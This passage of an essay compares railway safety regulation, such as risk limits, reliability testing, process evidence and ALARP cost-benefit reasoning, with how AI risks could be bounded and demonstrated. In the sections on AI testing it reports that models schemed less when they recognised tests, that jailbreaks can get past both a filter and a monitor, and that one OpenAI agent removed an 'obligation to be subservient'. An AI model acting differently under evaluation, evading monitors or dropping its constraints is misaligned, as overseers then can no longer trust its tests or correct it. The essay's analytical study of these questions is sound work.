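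A yearly limit suits companies' planning, as Koessler and colleagues note, but an attacker might need several years to develop a biological weapon, and the harm would fall outside the period. The limit could instead cover all the harm that this year's releases could cause, whenever it occurs. This would also stop a developer from averaging a risk over many years. For example, a model with a 1-in-10,000 chance of escaping control in its first month has an average risk of only 1 in 100,000 per year over ten years, but the danger to the public is the same.

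The limit must also specify which harms count. Koessler and colleagues suggest excluding indirect effects, such as harm from job losses caused by AI, and covering the whole world because companies offer their models globally. For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, they would usually limit the increase in risk that AI causes. They would state this increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

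### Sharing a risk budget

A limit for the whole industry would prevent total risk from growing with the number of models, but somebody would have to divide it. Engineers routinely divide a tolerable hazard rate among the parts of a signalling system. The American space industry had separate limits of 30 in a million for the three main dangers of a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic release and blast. According to Koessler and colleagues, it replaced them with a combined limit of 100 in a million to simplify licensing. The total limit hardly changed, but a launch company could now accept more risk from debris if it reduced the risk from toxic gas. An AI developer with a single combined limit could make similar trades between biological and cyber risks.

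Dividing a risk budget between competing companies is harder, because no single engineer designs the whole system. Suppose the limit for the whole industry is a one in a million chance of catastrophe per year, and there are five developers. With equal shares, each would get one in five million. A company that released three models would have about one in 15 million for each. Equal shares are simple, but they would give a small developer the same allowance as one with a billion users, and a company could gain a second share by splitting in two.

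Shares based on the number of users would avoid this but reward companies for growing quickly. A regulator could also let companies trade their shares, as governments do with permits for carbon emissions. Developers could then profit from making their models safer by selling whatever part of their share they did not need. They could also profit from underestimating their risk, and a regulator cannot measure the probability of a catastrophe as it can measure emissions. New companies would need a reserved share or would have to buy one from a competitor.

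The chance that at least one of several models causes a catastrophe is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the risks are independent. So if the companies' shares add up to the industry's limit and every company stays within its share, the total risk stays within the limit. The exception is a catastrophe that requires several models, such as an attack planned with one company's model and carried out with another's. Neither company would find this risk by assessing only its own model, so the regulator would have to set aside part of the limit for such cases.

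### Limits on capability in late 2026

Companies have so far avoided most of these questions by setting limits on capabilities. Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons and the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold that OpenAI's Astra reached both describe serious dangers, but neither includes a probability of harm. If ten times as many criminals wanted to misuse Astra, its abilities would be the same, and so presumably would its rating.

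In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a capability limit for the whole industry. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported on the original suggestion by Jakub Pachocki, who wanted developers to use perplexity as a shared measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from large amounts of text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub>, …, *p*<sub>*n*</sub>, then

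loss = −(ln *p*<sub>1</sub> + ln *p*<sub>2</sub> + … + ln *p*<sub>*n*</sub>) ÷ *n*

and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that gives two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing between four equally likely words each time. Lower figures mean better predictions, so the limit would be a minimum perplexity. Developers would agree not to go below it until they had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

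OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in a 30 November OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They say the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the post does not specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

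The proposal has some advantages over a risk threshold. Developers can calculate perplexity without guessing how many terrorists there are, and they can agree on a limit without agreeing on how bad extinction would be. OpenAI has also published its own figures, although Pachocki acknowledged that they help competitors. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes perplexity as a good candidate for such a measure.

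The disadvantage is that perplexity is an even less direct measure of harm than a test of dangerous abilities. Pachocki himself noted that different companies' figures are hard to compare, do not correspond to particular abilities and miss progress after pretraining, and that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) adds that developers could manipulate the measure. For example, they could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. If the model gave that letter no chance of appearing, its perplexity by the formula above would be infinite on any text that contained it. Larsen and colleagues still think the limit would do some good, though less than other ways of slowing AI development, and they consider it harder to manipulate than a promise to write a viable safety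 case.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models practise tasks such as solving problems and writing code. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, OpenAI's older models GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

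Kaplan also expects that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk that models depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. The limit could therefore make models more dangerous while their perplexity stayed the same.

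Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures are more closely related to loss of control than perplexity is, and a developer would find it harder to satisfy all of them by manipulating one figure. But they still apply to one model at a time, so even if every developer stayed just within the agreed limits, the total risk could keep growing as they released more models and more people used them.

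## Showing that a very low failure rate has been achieved

A limit on failures is only useful if a company can show that its system stays within it. The most direct way to show this is to run the system for a long time and count the failures, but for limits as strict as those on the railway, the test would take far too long to be practical.

### How long a test would have to run

Suppose a system fails at random, at a constant rate of *p* failures per hour. The chance that it runs for *t* hours without failing is *e*<sup>−*pt*</sup>. Engineers who want 95% confidence need a test so long that a system with this failure rate would get through it only 5% of the time:

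*e*<sup>−*pt*</sup> = 0.05, so *t* = −ln 0.05 ÷ *p* ≈ 3/*p*

A system that fails at a constant rate of *p* per hour has about a 5% chance of running for 3/*p* hours without a failure. A system with a higher failure rate would be even less likely to do so, so after 3/*p* hours without a failure the engineers can claim a rate of at most *p* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives a requirement of 4.6/*p* hours.

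Showing that a system meets the stricter of the two rail design targets, one failure in a billion hours, therefore takes 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years for a single unit. If the system fails once during the test, the total rises to about 4.7 billion hours.

Testing many units at once shortens the test, but not enough. A fleet of 5,000 trains that each run 4,000 hours a year would need 150 years to confirm the stricter target. The same fleet could confirm the looser target, one failure in ten million hours, in 18 months. But these trains would already be carrying passengers, so the evidence would come too late to support the decision to put them into service.

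Two papers from 1993 are the classic statements of the problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years on average.

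Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could extrapolate from the bugs they had already fixed. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target and run the program for hundreds of thousands of years to find the last one.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a successful test. Someone who knows nothing else about a program, and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. An observer who concludes from such a test that the program will probably last a million hours must have believed roughly that beforehand. Faults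 that rarely cause errors are also common. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

### How railways calculate a rate they cannot test

Railway engineers avoid the long test by treating random and systematic failures separately. For random failures, they look up the failure rates of resistors, capacitors, transistors and other components in handbooks and databases, which Gabler and Hiremath list. They then put these rates into a fault tree to calculate the rate for the whole system.

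Two fairly ordinary parts can together reach a very low rate. Suppose a signalling computer fails once in 100,000 hours. A manufacturer can show this at 95% confidence by running 100 of them for about four months without a failure. If two such computers check each other's results, and stop the trains within a minute of a disagreement, the rate at which both are faulty at the same time is roughly

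10<sup>-5</sup> × 10<sup>-5</sup> × (1/60 + 1/60) ≈ 3 × 10<sup>-12</sup> per hour

This is 300 times better than the stricter target, and nobody has had to test anything for a billion hours.

The calculation is invalid if both computers run the same program and the program contains a mistake, because they will then agree on the wrong answer. The European Commission defines a systematic failure as one that occurs repeatedly under a particular combination of inputs or conditions, and a second copy of the program offers no protection against it. Having another team write a second version helps less than one might expect, because different programmers make similar mistakes and some inputs are difficult for everyone. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which such versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

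For systematic faults, companies therefore rely on the development processes that point 2.5.7 requires. Jovicic explains that the rail standards treat the rate of systematic failures as impossible to quantify. Companies instead follow a quality process meant to minimise human error at each stage, and a safety process meant to reduce the remaining errors. The new edition of the signalling standard, CENELEC's *EN 50129:2026* (2026), keeps this approach, and its draft has a compulsory annex of techniques for avoiding systematic faults.

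### The dispute over process evidence

A demanding process surely makes dangerous mistakes less likely, but there is dispute over whether it also justifies claiming a failure rate such as one in a billion hours.

In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini considered a development method that had succeeded in all *n* of its previous projects. For someone with no other information, the chance that it succeeds again is

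(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

If the first 20 products all met their targets, the estimated probability that the next one will too is 21/22, which leaves about a 5% chance that it misses. This estimate is optimistic, because nobody could have observed the first 20 for long enough to know that they had met their targets.

Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, called it "astonishing" that experts still disagreed about what a company could claim after following the practices for a given safety integrity level in IEC 61508, the general standard on which the rail standards build. They also found little hard evidence of how well these practices work, because nobody had systematically collected it.

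The standards contain similar doubts. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at the most demanding level, but another states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. IEC's new rail standard, from 2025, includes a section on preventing the misuse of safety integrity levels.

Littlewood and Strigini reject two views about failure probabilities for software. Some experts would stop using them, because they think a number that nobody can check encourages self-deception. Others accept that nobody can demonstrate one failure in a billion hours, and conclude that regulators are right to certify systems without a demonstration. The second argument is weak, because the impossibility of the proper test does not make an easier one sufficient. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the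 uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it, and that people who disagree about two processes are disagreeing about which one leads to fewer accidents. If the evidence falls short of the target, they would rather say so and let society decide whether to accept the risk.

They also suggest that process evidence is better interpreted as support for a claim about the probability that the program is perfect, because careful development aims to leave no dangerous faults. It supports a claim about the failure rate only indirectly.

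The difference matters for systems with long service lives. Over 30 years, the fleet of 5,000 trains would run for 600 million hours. A program with a failure rate of exactly one per billion hours would have about a 45% chance of failing somewhere in the fleet during that time, compared with at most a 1% chance for a program that was 99% likely to be perfect. But if the second program did contain a fault, every train would have the same one, and it might cause frequent failures.

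In rail, process evidence seems reasonable as one part of the safety argument, because engineers have built similar systems for decades and can usually design them to stop the trains when a fault occurs.

### Testing AI models

The AI failures that matter most are nearly all systematic. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a jailbreak that works on one copy will generally work on the others. Such a failure closely fits the legal definition of a systematic failure. No database of component failure rates can help, and neither can running a second copy as a check.

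Developers can add other safeguards, such as a filter and a separate model that monitors conversations. If each misses 1% of dangerous requests and they fail independently, one dangerous request in 10,000 gets past both. But if the monitor misses half of the requests that the filter misses, perhaps because the same disguise works on both, one in 200 gets through.

The number of tests needed is less of an obstacle for AI than for trains. Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and a test rig can try ten a second, about 16 days of testing could replace centuries of use. AI developers can similarly run many copies of a model at once. If three million test conversations produced no dangerous answer, the rule of three would support a rate of at most one in a million conversations. Littlewood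 and Strigini pointed out in 2011 that when long simulated tests become easy to run, the main doubts become whether the tests are realistic and whether they can detect failures.

Ladkin and Littlewood are strict about both. The future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as the tested ones, because a single unusual input can matter. In their example, a particular combination of inputs switches the software into a maintenance mode. The software could run perfectly for years, then fail regularly for a new customer who used that combination.

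A jailbreak works in much the same way, except that people look for it on purpose. Someone who finds one can publish it, and a request that almost never appeared in the tests may then appear thousands of times a day. An attacker can also use the rule of three, since a prompt that gets past the safeguards 2% of the time has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 150 attempts. The failure rate in ordinary use is therefore weak evidence of how well a model resists a determined user.

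Ladkin and Littlewood say that failure detection also has to be perfect. A collision between trains is hard to miss, but only an expert may be able to tell whether laboratory instructions would work. If the people or programs that grade the answers randomly miss one failure in ten, the developer can correct for this by running slightly more tests. If they miss every failure of a certain kind, those failures will stay hidden however many tests the developer runs.

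### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a train's brakes, an AI model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The 2025 study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research reduced scheming also found that models often mentioned in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and that they schemed less when they believed this. The researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from better recognition of tests, so scheming might have fallen less in real use than in the tests.

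Suppose a model recognises 90% of its tests as tests and always behaves well in those. Three million tests without a failure then count as only 300,000, and the developer can claim a failure rate of at most one in 100,000 instead of one in a million. If the model recognises all of them, the tests provide no evidence about how it behaves the rest of the time. To correct for this, the developer would need to know how many tests the model recognised, and its output may not always show this.

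Developers may also be wrong about what affects their own system. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured the assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. Engineers could find this dependency by changing one thing at a time, but a test of an AI model differs from real use in many small ways, and it is hard to know which of them affect the model's behavior.

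Tests of ability have a different weakness, which researchers call under-elicitation. The testers may fail to get the model to do something it can do, even if the model is not deceiving them. The novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had little training in using AI, so the trial may have measured their skill with the models as much as the models' knowledge of biology. Better prompts and tools can also bring out new abilities months after release, without any change to the weights.

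It is unclear how much of the evidence from earlier versions applies to a new one. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even a small correction to a program can introduce a new fault, and that only a long period of operation without failure can show that it has not. Retraining a model changes far more than a typical bug fix does, and developers release new models every few months.

### Working back from a strict limit

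The difficulty is even greater for a developer that has to meet a limit such as the one in ten million per year in Buhl and colleagues' illustration. In the earlier example of biological attacks, with one attempt every five years and a 5% chance that a success kills at least 1,000 people, the model could then raise the group's chance of success by at most

10<sup>-7</sup> ÷ (0.2 × 0.05) = 10<sup>-5</sup>

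which means from 1% to 1.001%. To detect such a small difference by the usual statistical standards, a trial like Hong and colleagues' would need about 1.5 billion people in each group.

The developer could argue instead that the model gives no help at all. This resembles the claim that a program is perfect, and it avoids the impossible trial. But suppose there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong and the model actually doubles the group's chance of success. The yearly risk is then

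0.01 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 10<sup>-6</sup>

or ten times the limit. The developer would have to be 99.9% sure of its argument. An expert might reasonably be very confident that a weak model cannot help, but it is hard to think of evidence about a frontier model that would justify 99.9% confidence and not just 99%.

### What incident records can show

Records of real failures avoid some of the problems with tests, because the models were doing real work. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps), most of them from May or June.

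These cases would refute any safety case that claimed such failures could not happen. They also help to identify hazards. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes one agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient". A developer could enter this kind of failure in its hazard record and look for safeguards against it without knowing how often it happens.

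Turning 19 cases into a rate requires knowing how much work the agents did. The rate is about one in 500,000 if they carried out ten million tasks, and about one in 50 million if they carried out a billion. Chance adds relatively little uncertainty. If the cases were independent and the count complete, the long-run average for the same amount of work would probably lie between 11 and 30 cases.

The count is unlikely to be complete. OpenAI rated two of the October cases "critical", but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. If critical cases can go unnoticed for that long, the company may well have missed less serious ones. The number also depends on the rules for reporting. The six September cases were the first that OpenAI published under a new disclosure framework, and *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that the company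 was only then introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally. More reports in the following months could mean that the agents had become more dangerous, or that OpenAI had become better at noticing incidents.

For the same reason, a competitor with no published cases is not necessarily safer. A regulator that compared companies by their number of reports would reward those that looked least carefully for incidents. To compare them fairly, it would need a common definition of an incident, figures for how much each company's agents do, and an estimate of how many incidents each company misses. It could estimate the share missed by staging failures and counting how many each company's monitoring detects.

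Incident records provide even less evidence about catastrophes. ChatGPT appeared four years ago, and no AI model has since caused an event that killed 1,000 people. By the rule of three, four years without such an event support only the claim that the rate is at most 0.75 a year, or three catastrophes every four years. This bound also assumes that the risk has stayed constant, although the models have become much more capable.

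### Small changes in the assumptions

Since neither tests nor incident records can establish the rate of a catastrophe, a developer has to calculate it from a risk model. Rail law sets a useful standard for such calculations in point 2.5.12. The method must correctly reflect the system in all its operating modes, and minor changes in the assumptions must not significantly change the safety requirements.

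In their 2026 review, Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues that adapts the nuclear industry's risk assessment methods to AI. Assessors judge the model's capabilities, its knowledge of particular subjects, what it can access and act on, and the areas of life it could affect. They trace how these could lead to harm, working forward from the model and backward from the harm, and rate what they find on standard scales. This gives a risk band for each area, with a record of the assumptions behind it.

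Bands make it easier to pass the second part of the rail test, because a small change in one judgement will usually leave the risk in the same band. However, a band may be too wide to show whether a model meets the limit, as when the band runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year and the limit is 1 in 30,000. A very small change could also move an estimate near the edge of one band into the next.

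Risk models that multiply probabilities, like the existing ones for AI-assisted cyberattacks, give more precise results but are more sensitive to their inputs. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and the developer calculates that a filter has to stop 90% of attackers to meet the limit. If the true chance is 60% at each step, the risk is about twice as high ((0.6 ÷ 0.5)<sup>4</sup> ≈ 2.1), and the filter has to stop about 95%. With eight steps, the risk is 4.3 times as high, and the filter has to stop almost 98%. Experts could easily disagree by ten percentage points about a step that nobody has observed, so this calculation would probably fail the test.

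Many inputs are very uncertain. If experts give each of three inputs a range whose top is ten times its bottom, the top of the range for their product is about 54 times its bottom when the errors in the inputs are independent, and 1,000 times when all three inputs are too high or too low together. More careful arithmetic cannot narrow this range without better evidence about the inputs.

The first part of the test is also difficult for AI. A developer would have to consider the model with its filters working, with tools it did not have at release, and perhaps after someone has stolen it and removed the safeguards. Jackson and colleagues point out that classical risk assessment assumes engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, whereas language models work in open-ended settings and can produce errors that look convincing.

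A developer with a poor estimate can still pass the second part, because the rule is about whether the *requirements* change. If experts disagree about whether there would be one attempted attack in 50 years or ten a year, but both figures imply that only vetted researchers should have access to a certain ability, the developer has to do the same thing either way. But a requirement that a filter stop exactly 90% of attackers would change with almost every new opinion.

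### What machine-checked proof can add

A mathematical proof can cover all of a program's possible inputs, which testing cannot do. Engineers write down exactly what the program must or must not do, then prove from its code that it always complies. A separate program, the proof checker, verifies every step.

Railway engineers have used such methods for decades. They used the B method to prove that the safety-critical software for the driverless Line 14 of the Paris Metro, which opened in 1998, matched its specification. Signalling suits this approach because many of its rules are precise. For example, the software must never give two trains permission to enter the same section of track. A station with a total of 50 points and signals, each with two positions, has about 10<sup>15</sup> possible combinations. That is too many to test one by one, but a single proof can cover them all.

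The main obstacle to formal verification used to be the amount of work it took. The proof for seL4, a small but central part of an operating system, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes how the company's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

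According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs that use these libraries. They show that each program finishes normally, without a crash or memory error, for any input under 64 megabytes. No amount of failure-free testing could establish this for every such input. But a program can finish normally and still give the wrong answer. For instance, an image library might display the wrong picture without violating anything Claude proved.

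In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini warned that a proof may contain an error, and that the formal description it relies on may not match the real system and its surroundings. Proof checkers have greatly reduced the first problem, but the second remains. For example, the guarantee for the 123 libraries assumes that the real processor and operating system behave like the simplified versions in the proof. Littlewood and Strigini added in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false, so it is hard to say how much confidence a proof deserves in practice.

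AI developers could use proofs to strengthen several parts of a safety case. They could prove that the software guarding the model weights has no memory errors, which thieves often exploit, or that a sandbox never opens a network connection. These are properties of conventional programs, so the proofs hold even if the model is unpredictable. They would not stop an employee from copying the weights or giving the model access it should not have.

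Proving that a model never behaves in a certain way requires an exact definition of that behaviour, and nobody has one for helping someone build a biological weapon. The same explanation of how to grow a virus can help one reader develop a vaccine and another plan an attack, depending on their intentions, which are not part of the program. A developer could prove that its software carries out every calculation in the model correctly, but a model can give dangerous advice without any calculation error.

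Developers can partly avoid this problem by moving a safety function out of the model. If an AI agent makes payments for a company, a short conventional program could reject any payment above €1,000, and engineers could prove that it does so whatever the agent attempts. This works only for harms that a simple program can recognise, which excludes a conversation in which a user gradually learns how to make a pathogen more infectious.

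## Reducing risk until further measures cost too much

A company that cannot prove how rarely its system will fail can still show what it has done to make failure less likely. British law relies heavily on this kind of evidence. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires companies to control risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (2025), a review by the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), treats this as essentially the same as the duty to keep risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A company must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost far too much for the risk it would remove.

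### The legal test

The standard interpretation comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case. Part of an underground roadway had collapsed and killed a miner, Mr Edwards. According to the Barbados Labour Department's *Reasonably Practicable*, the Board argued that shoring up the roadway would have been too expensive. But the Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. An owner could avoid liability only by proving that this was not reasonably practicable, as CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017) explains.

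Under Lord Asquith's test, the owner weighs the risk against the sacrifice needed to avoid it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave the measure out only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk. So a company has to adopt a measure that costs somewhat more than it is worth, even though it would reject that measure in an ordinary investment appraisal. It also has to control each risk separately, without offsetting one against another.

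No court has settled how far costs must exceed benefits before the disproportion is gross. ORR cites a rule of thumb that HSE submitted to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Under this rule, costs can be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, two times for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public before they are grossly disproportionate. Transport for London typically uses a factor of three, but most of the companies that ORR interviewed decide case by case.

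The law favours safety when weighing it against cost, and one explanation is that *Railway industry guidance on managing risks* treats the word "gross" in "gross disproportion" as an allowance for uncertainty, because nobody can estimate the harm from rare accidents well. For example, the train crashes at Southall and Ladbroke Grove were similar in many ways, but the first killed seven people and the second 31.

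Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, suggests instead that the court was making up for the low value placed on a life in 1949. Mr Edwards's widow received £984, or about £27,000 in 2009 prices. By 2009 the official value of preventing a death was £1.59 million, about 60 times as much, so Evans sees no further need for gross disproportion. The rail regulator disagreed, arguing that Parliament would have chosen different words in 1974 if it had wanted a different test. Evans's argument is persuasive for risks that engineers can measure well. A margin is still justified for risks they cannot measure well, and it may have to be much wider than a factor of ten.

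### Good practice first, then three bands

Companies rarely need to do a cost-benefit analysis. ORR found that for most safety measures, a legal requirement or established good practice already determines what to do. Good practice is therefore a minimum, and a company would struggle to defend doing less. Gilmartin writes in *Is there a balance between safety and costs?* that it is "extremely hard to justify making safety worse" to save money. Cost-benefit analysis is for novel or complex cases, and even then ORR does not accept it as the only argument.

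The duty also fits into a wider scheme with three bands of risk:

- **Unacceptable:** the company has to reduce the risk, whatever the cost, or stop the activity.
- **Tolerable:** the company may continue if it has reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable.
- **Broadly acceptable:** the risk is so low that the company normally need not look for further measures.

For the public, HSE sets the boundaries between the bands at annual risks of death of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million. A passenger with an annual risk of 1 in 50,000 is in the middle band, so the railway may keep running but has to consider what else it could do to reduce the risk.

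The rail industry uses the bands mainly to decide where to look first. It then compares the cost of each possible measure with its benefit, without considering the total risk to the passenger. This is hard to reconcile with HSE's rule of thumb, in which the factor rises with the risk. It also means that a company can pass the test for every measure without asking how much risk is left.

ORR sees no conflict between the British duty and the Common Safety Method, and a company can meet both with one risk assessment. A code of practice or a reference system will usually reflect good practice. If a company estimates the risk explicitly, it can use ALARP to choose between designs, as the company building the station footbridge did. The main difference is that the Common Safety Method applies when there is a significant change, whereas the British duty also applies when nothing is changing. Companies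 have to review their safeguards regularly, so they must consider a cheap new device even if their existing safeguards were approved ten years ago.

### Putting a price on risk

British railways use the value of preventing a fatality to compare the cost of a safety measure with the deaths it would prevent. The value was £2,467,000 in 2024, and RSSB's *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates* announced a further revision in 2025–26.

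The figure largely reflects what people say they would pay for a slightly lower risk of death, not the price of any particular person's life. If a million people would each pay about £2.47 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, together they would pay £2,467,000 to prevent one expected death, or save one "statistical life".

Suppose better lighting and fences at a group of stations would reduce expected deaths from 0.10 to 0.04 a year for 25 years. Ignoring injuries and discounting, the benefit is

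0.06 × 25 × £2,467,000 ≈ £3.7 million

If the work costs £5 million, the ratio of cost to benefit is about 1.4, and the company should go ahead. At £15 million the ratio is about 4. That exceeds the factor of two for low risks to the public, so the company could refuse, though it would still have to look for a cheaper way to reduce the risk. Nexus, which runs the metro in Tyne and Wear, found that the cost of rebuilding its escalators would be grossly disproportionate to the mostly minor injuries on them. It paid instead for a safety campaign aimed at people with luggage, vulnerable people and drunk passengers.

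The official value is the same for a death in a disaster as for a death in a small accident. Evans reports that three major British studies found no reason to value deaths in large accidents more highly. One of them also found that people valued rail and road safety about equally, even after the Ladbroke Grove crash. The Swiss railways, by contrast, give large accidents extra weight.

### The decision not to fit automatic train protection

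The best-known British test of this reasoning concerned automatic train protection (ATP), which monitors a train continuously and brakes it if the driver is going too fast or misses a signal. The official report on the Clapham crash, which killed 35 people in 1988, recommended ATP for the whole network. British Rail tried ATP on two lines and found that it worked. But in 1994 British Rail estimated that fitting it everywhere would have a net cash cost of about £759 million over 20 years, according to the parliamentary record, Hansard (*HC Deb 05 November 1996*).

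Evans's summary, which discounts later costs and benefits by 8% a year, gives these figures:

| Item | Present value |
|---|---|
| Cost of ATP | £482 million |
| Deaths and injuries avoided | £25 million |
| Damage and disruption avoided | £32 million |

At the official value of the time, £784,000 per death avoided, the avoided casualties amount to about 32 deaths. Subtracting the avoided damage from the cost leaves £450 million, or about £14 million per death avoided, which is 18 times the official value. BBC News' *Counting the cost of a life* (1999) also reported the £14 million figure. If the avoided damage is counted as a benefit instead, the cost is only about 8.5 times the benefits. With a factor of two or three, ATP fails the test either way, but with a factor of ten, it fails only if the avoided damage is subtracted from the cost.

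In March 1995 the transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, accepted advice that fitting automatic train protection (ATP) across the rail network was not justifiable. Part of the reasoning, recorded in Hansard (*HC Deb 30 March 1995*), was that the accidents ATP would prevent accounted for about 3% of deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides, and that other safety investments would probably save more lives for the money. Mawhinney still wanted ATP considered for new high-speed lines and major resignalling work.

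The railways developed a simpler device, the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which stops a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. In 1999 Evans expected it to provide 70% of the benefits of ATP for 15% of the cost. It turned out to be much more expensive, and he later estimated its cost at £550 million and its benefits at £99 million. TPWS would therefore also have failed the usual test, unless a factor well above three applied. But the government had made it compulsory by regulation in 1999, so companies did not have to decide whether it was reasonably practicable.

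On 5 October 1999, before the new system was in place, a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and collided with another, killing 31 people. ATP would have prevented the crash, according to the trade magazine StrategicRISK. The deputy prime minister, John Prescott, promised that cost would "not be a consideration" in choosing a new safety system. Evans told the BBC the next day that the 1995 decision had been correct. He thought analysts should now expect ATP to save more lives, but not enough to justify its cost. The arithmetic mostly supports him, since doubling the estimate of deaths avoided would still have left the cost at about £7 million per death avoided, nine times the official value.

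The joint inquiry by Professor Uff and Lord Cullen, which reported in 2001, recommended no significant extension of British Rail's ATP, the system rejected in 1995, according to Brightmine's *The future for UK train protection systems*. But it still asked for more protection than the 1995 decision had provided. Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain* reports that the inquiry called for a law requiring full automatic protection by 2008 on every route where trains exceed 160 km/h.

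The crash showed that the public might not accept the result of British Rail's calculation. One crash could not show that the calculation was wrong, since British Rail had assumed that such crashes would occasionally happen. American politicians reacted in much the same way after a collision at Chatsworth, California, killed 25 people in 2008. Congress made a similar system compulsory, although its safety benefits were worth only about 5% of its cost.

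Between the installation of TPWS and early 2012, Britain had no fatal accident of the kind ATP prevents, which reduced the remaining benefit of a fuller system. The same kind of reasoning continues today. *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (Godfrey and Hines, 2026) reports that after a collision at Salisbury, Network Rail, which runs the tracks, reconsidered whether to modify existing TPWS equipment and decided that the changes were not reasonably practicable.

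### The same arithmetic for extinction

ALARP needs a finite figure for the harm from extinction. The value of preventing a fatality provides one if the calculation covers only people who are alive now. With a world population of 8 billion, a safeguard that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million saves

8 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>-6</sup> = 8,000 statistical lives

At a rounded £2 million each, these are worth £16 billion, or almost £20 billion at the 2024 British value. If a factor of ten applied to the £16 billion, a developer would have to spend up to £160 billion on the safeguard before it could call the cost grossly disproportionate.

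The calculation is decisive only if the one-in-a-million figure is well founded. Suppose everyone agrees that a safeguard costing £1 billion would remove a tenth of the extinction risk from a new model, and they disagree only about how large that risk is.

| Extinction risk without the safeguard | Reduction | Value at £2 million per life | Cost ÷ value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | £1.6 trillion | 0.0006 |
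| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | £16 billion | 0.06 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million | £160 million | 6 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10 billion | £1.6 million | 625 |

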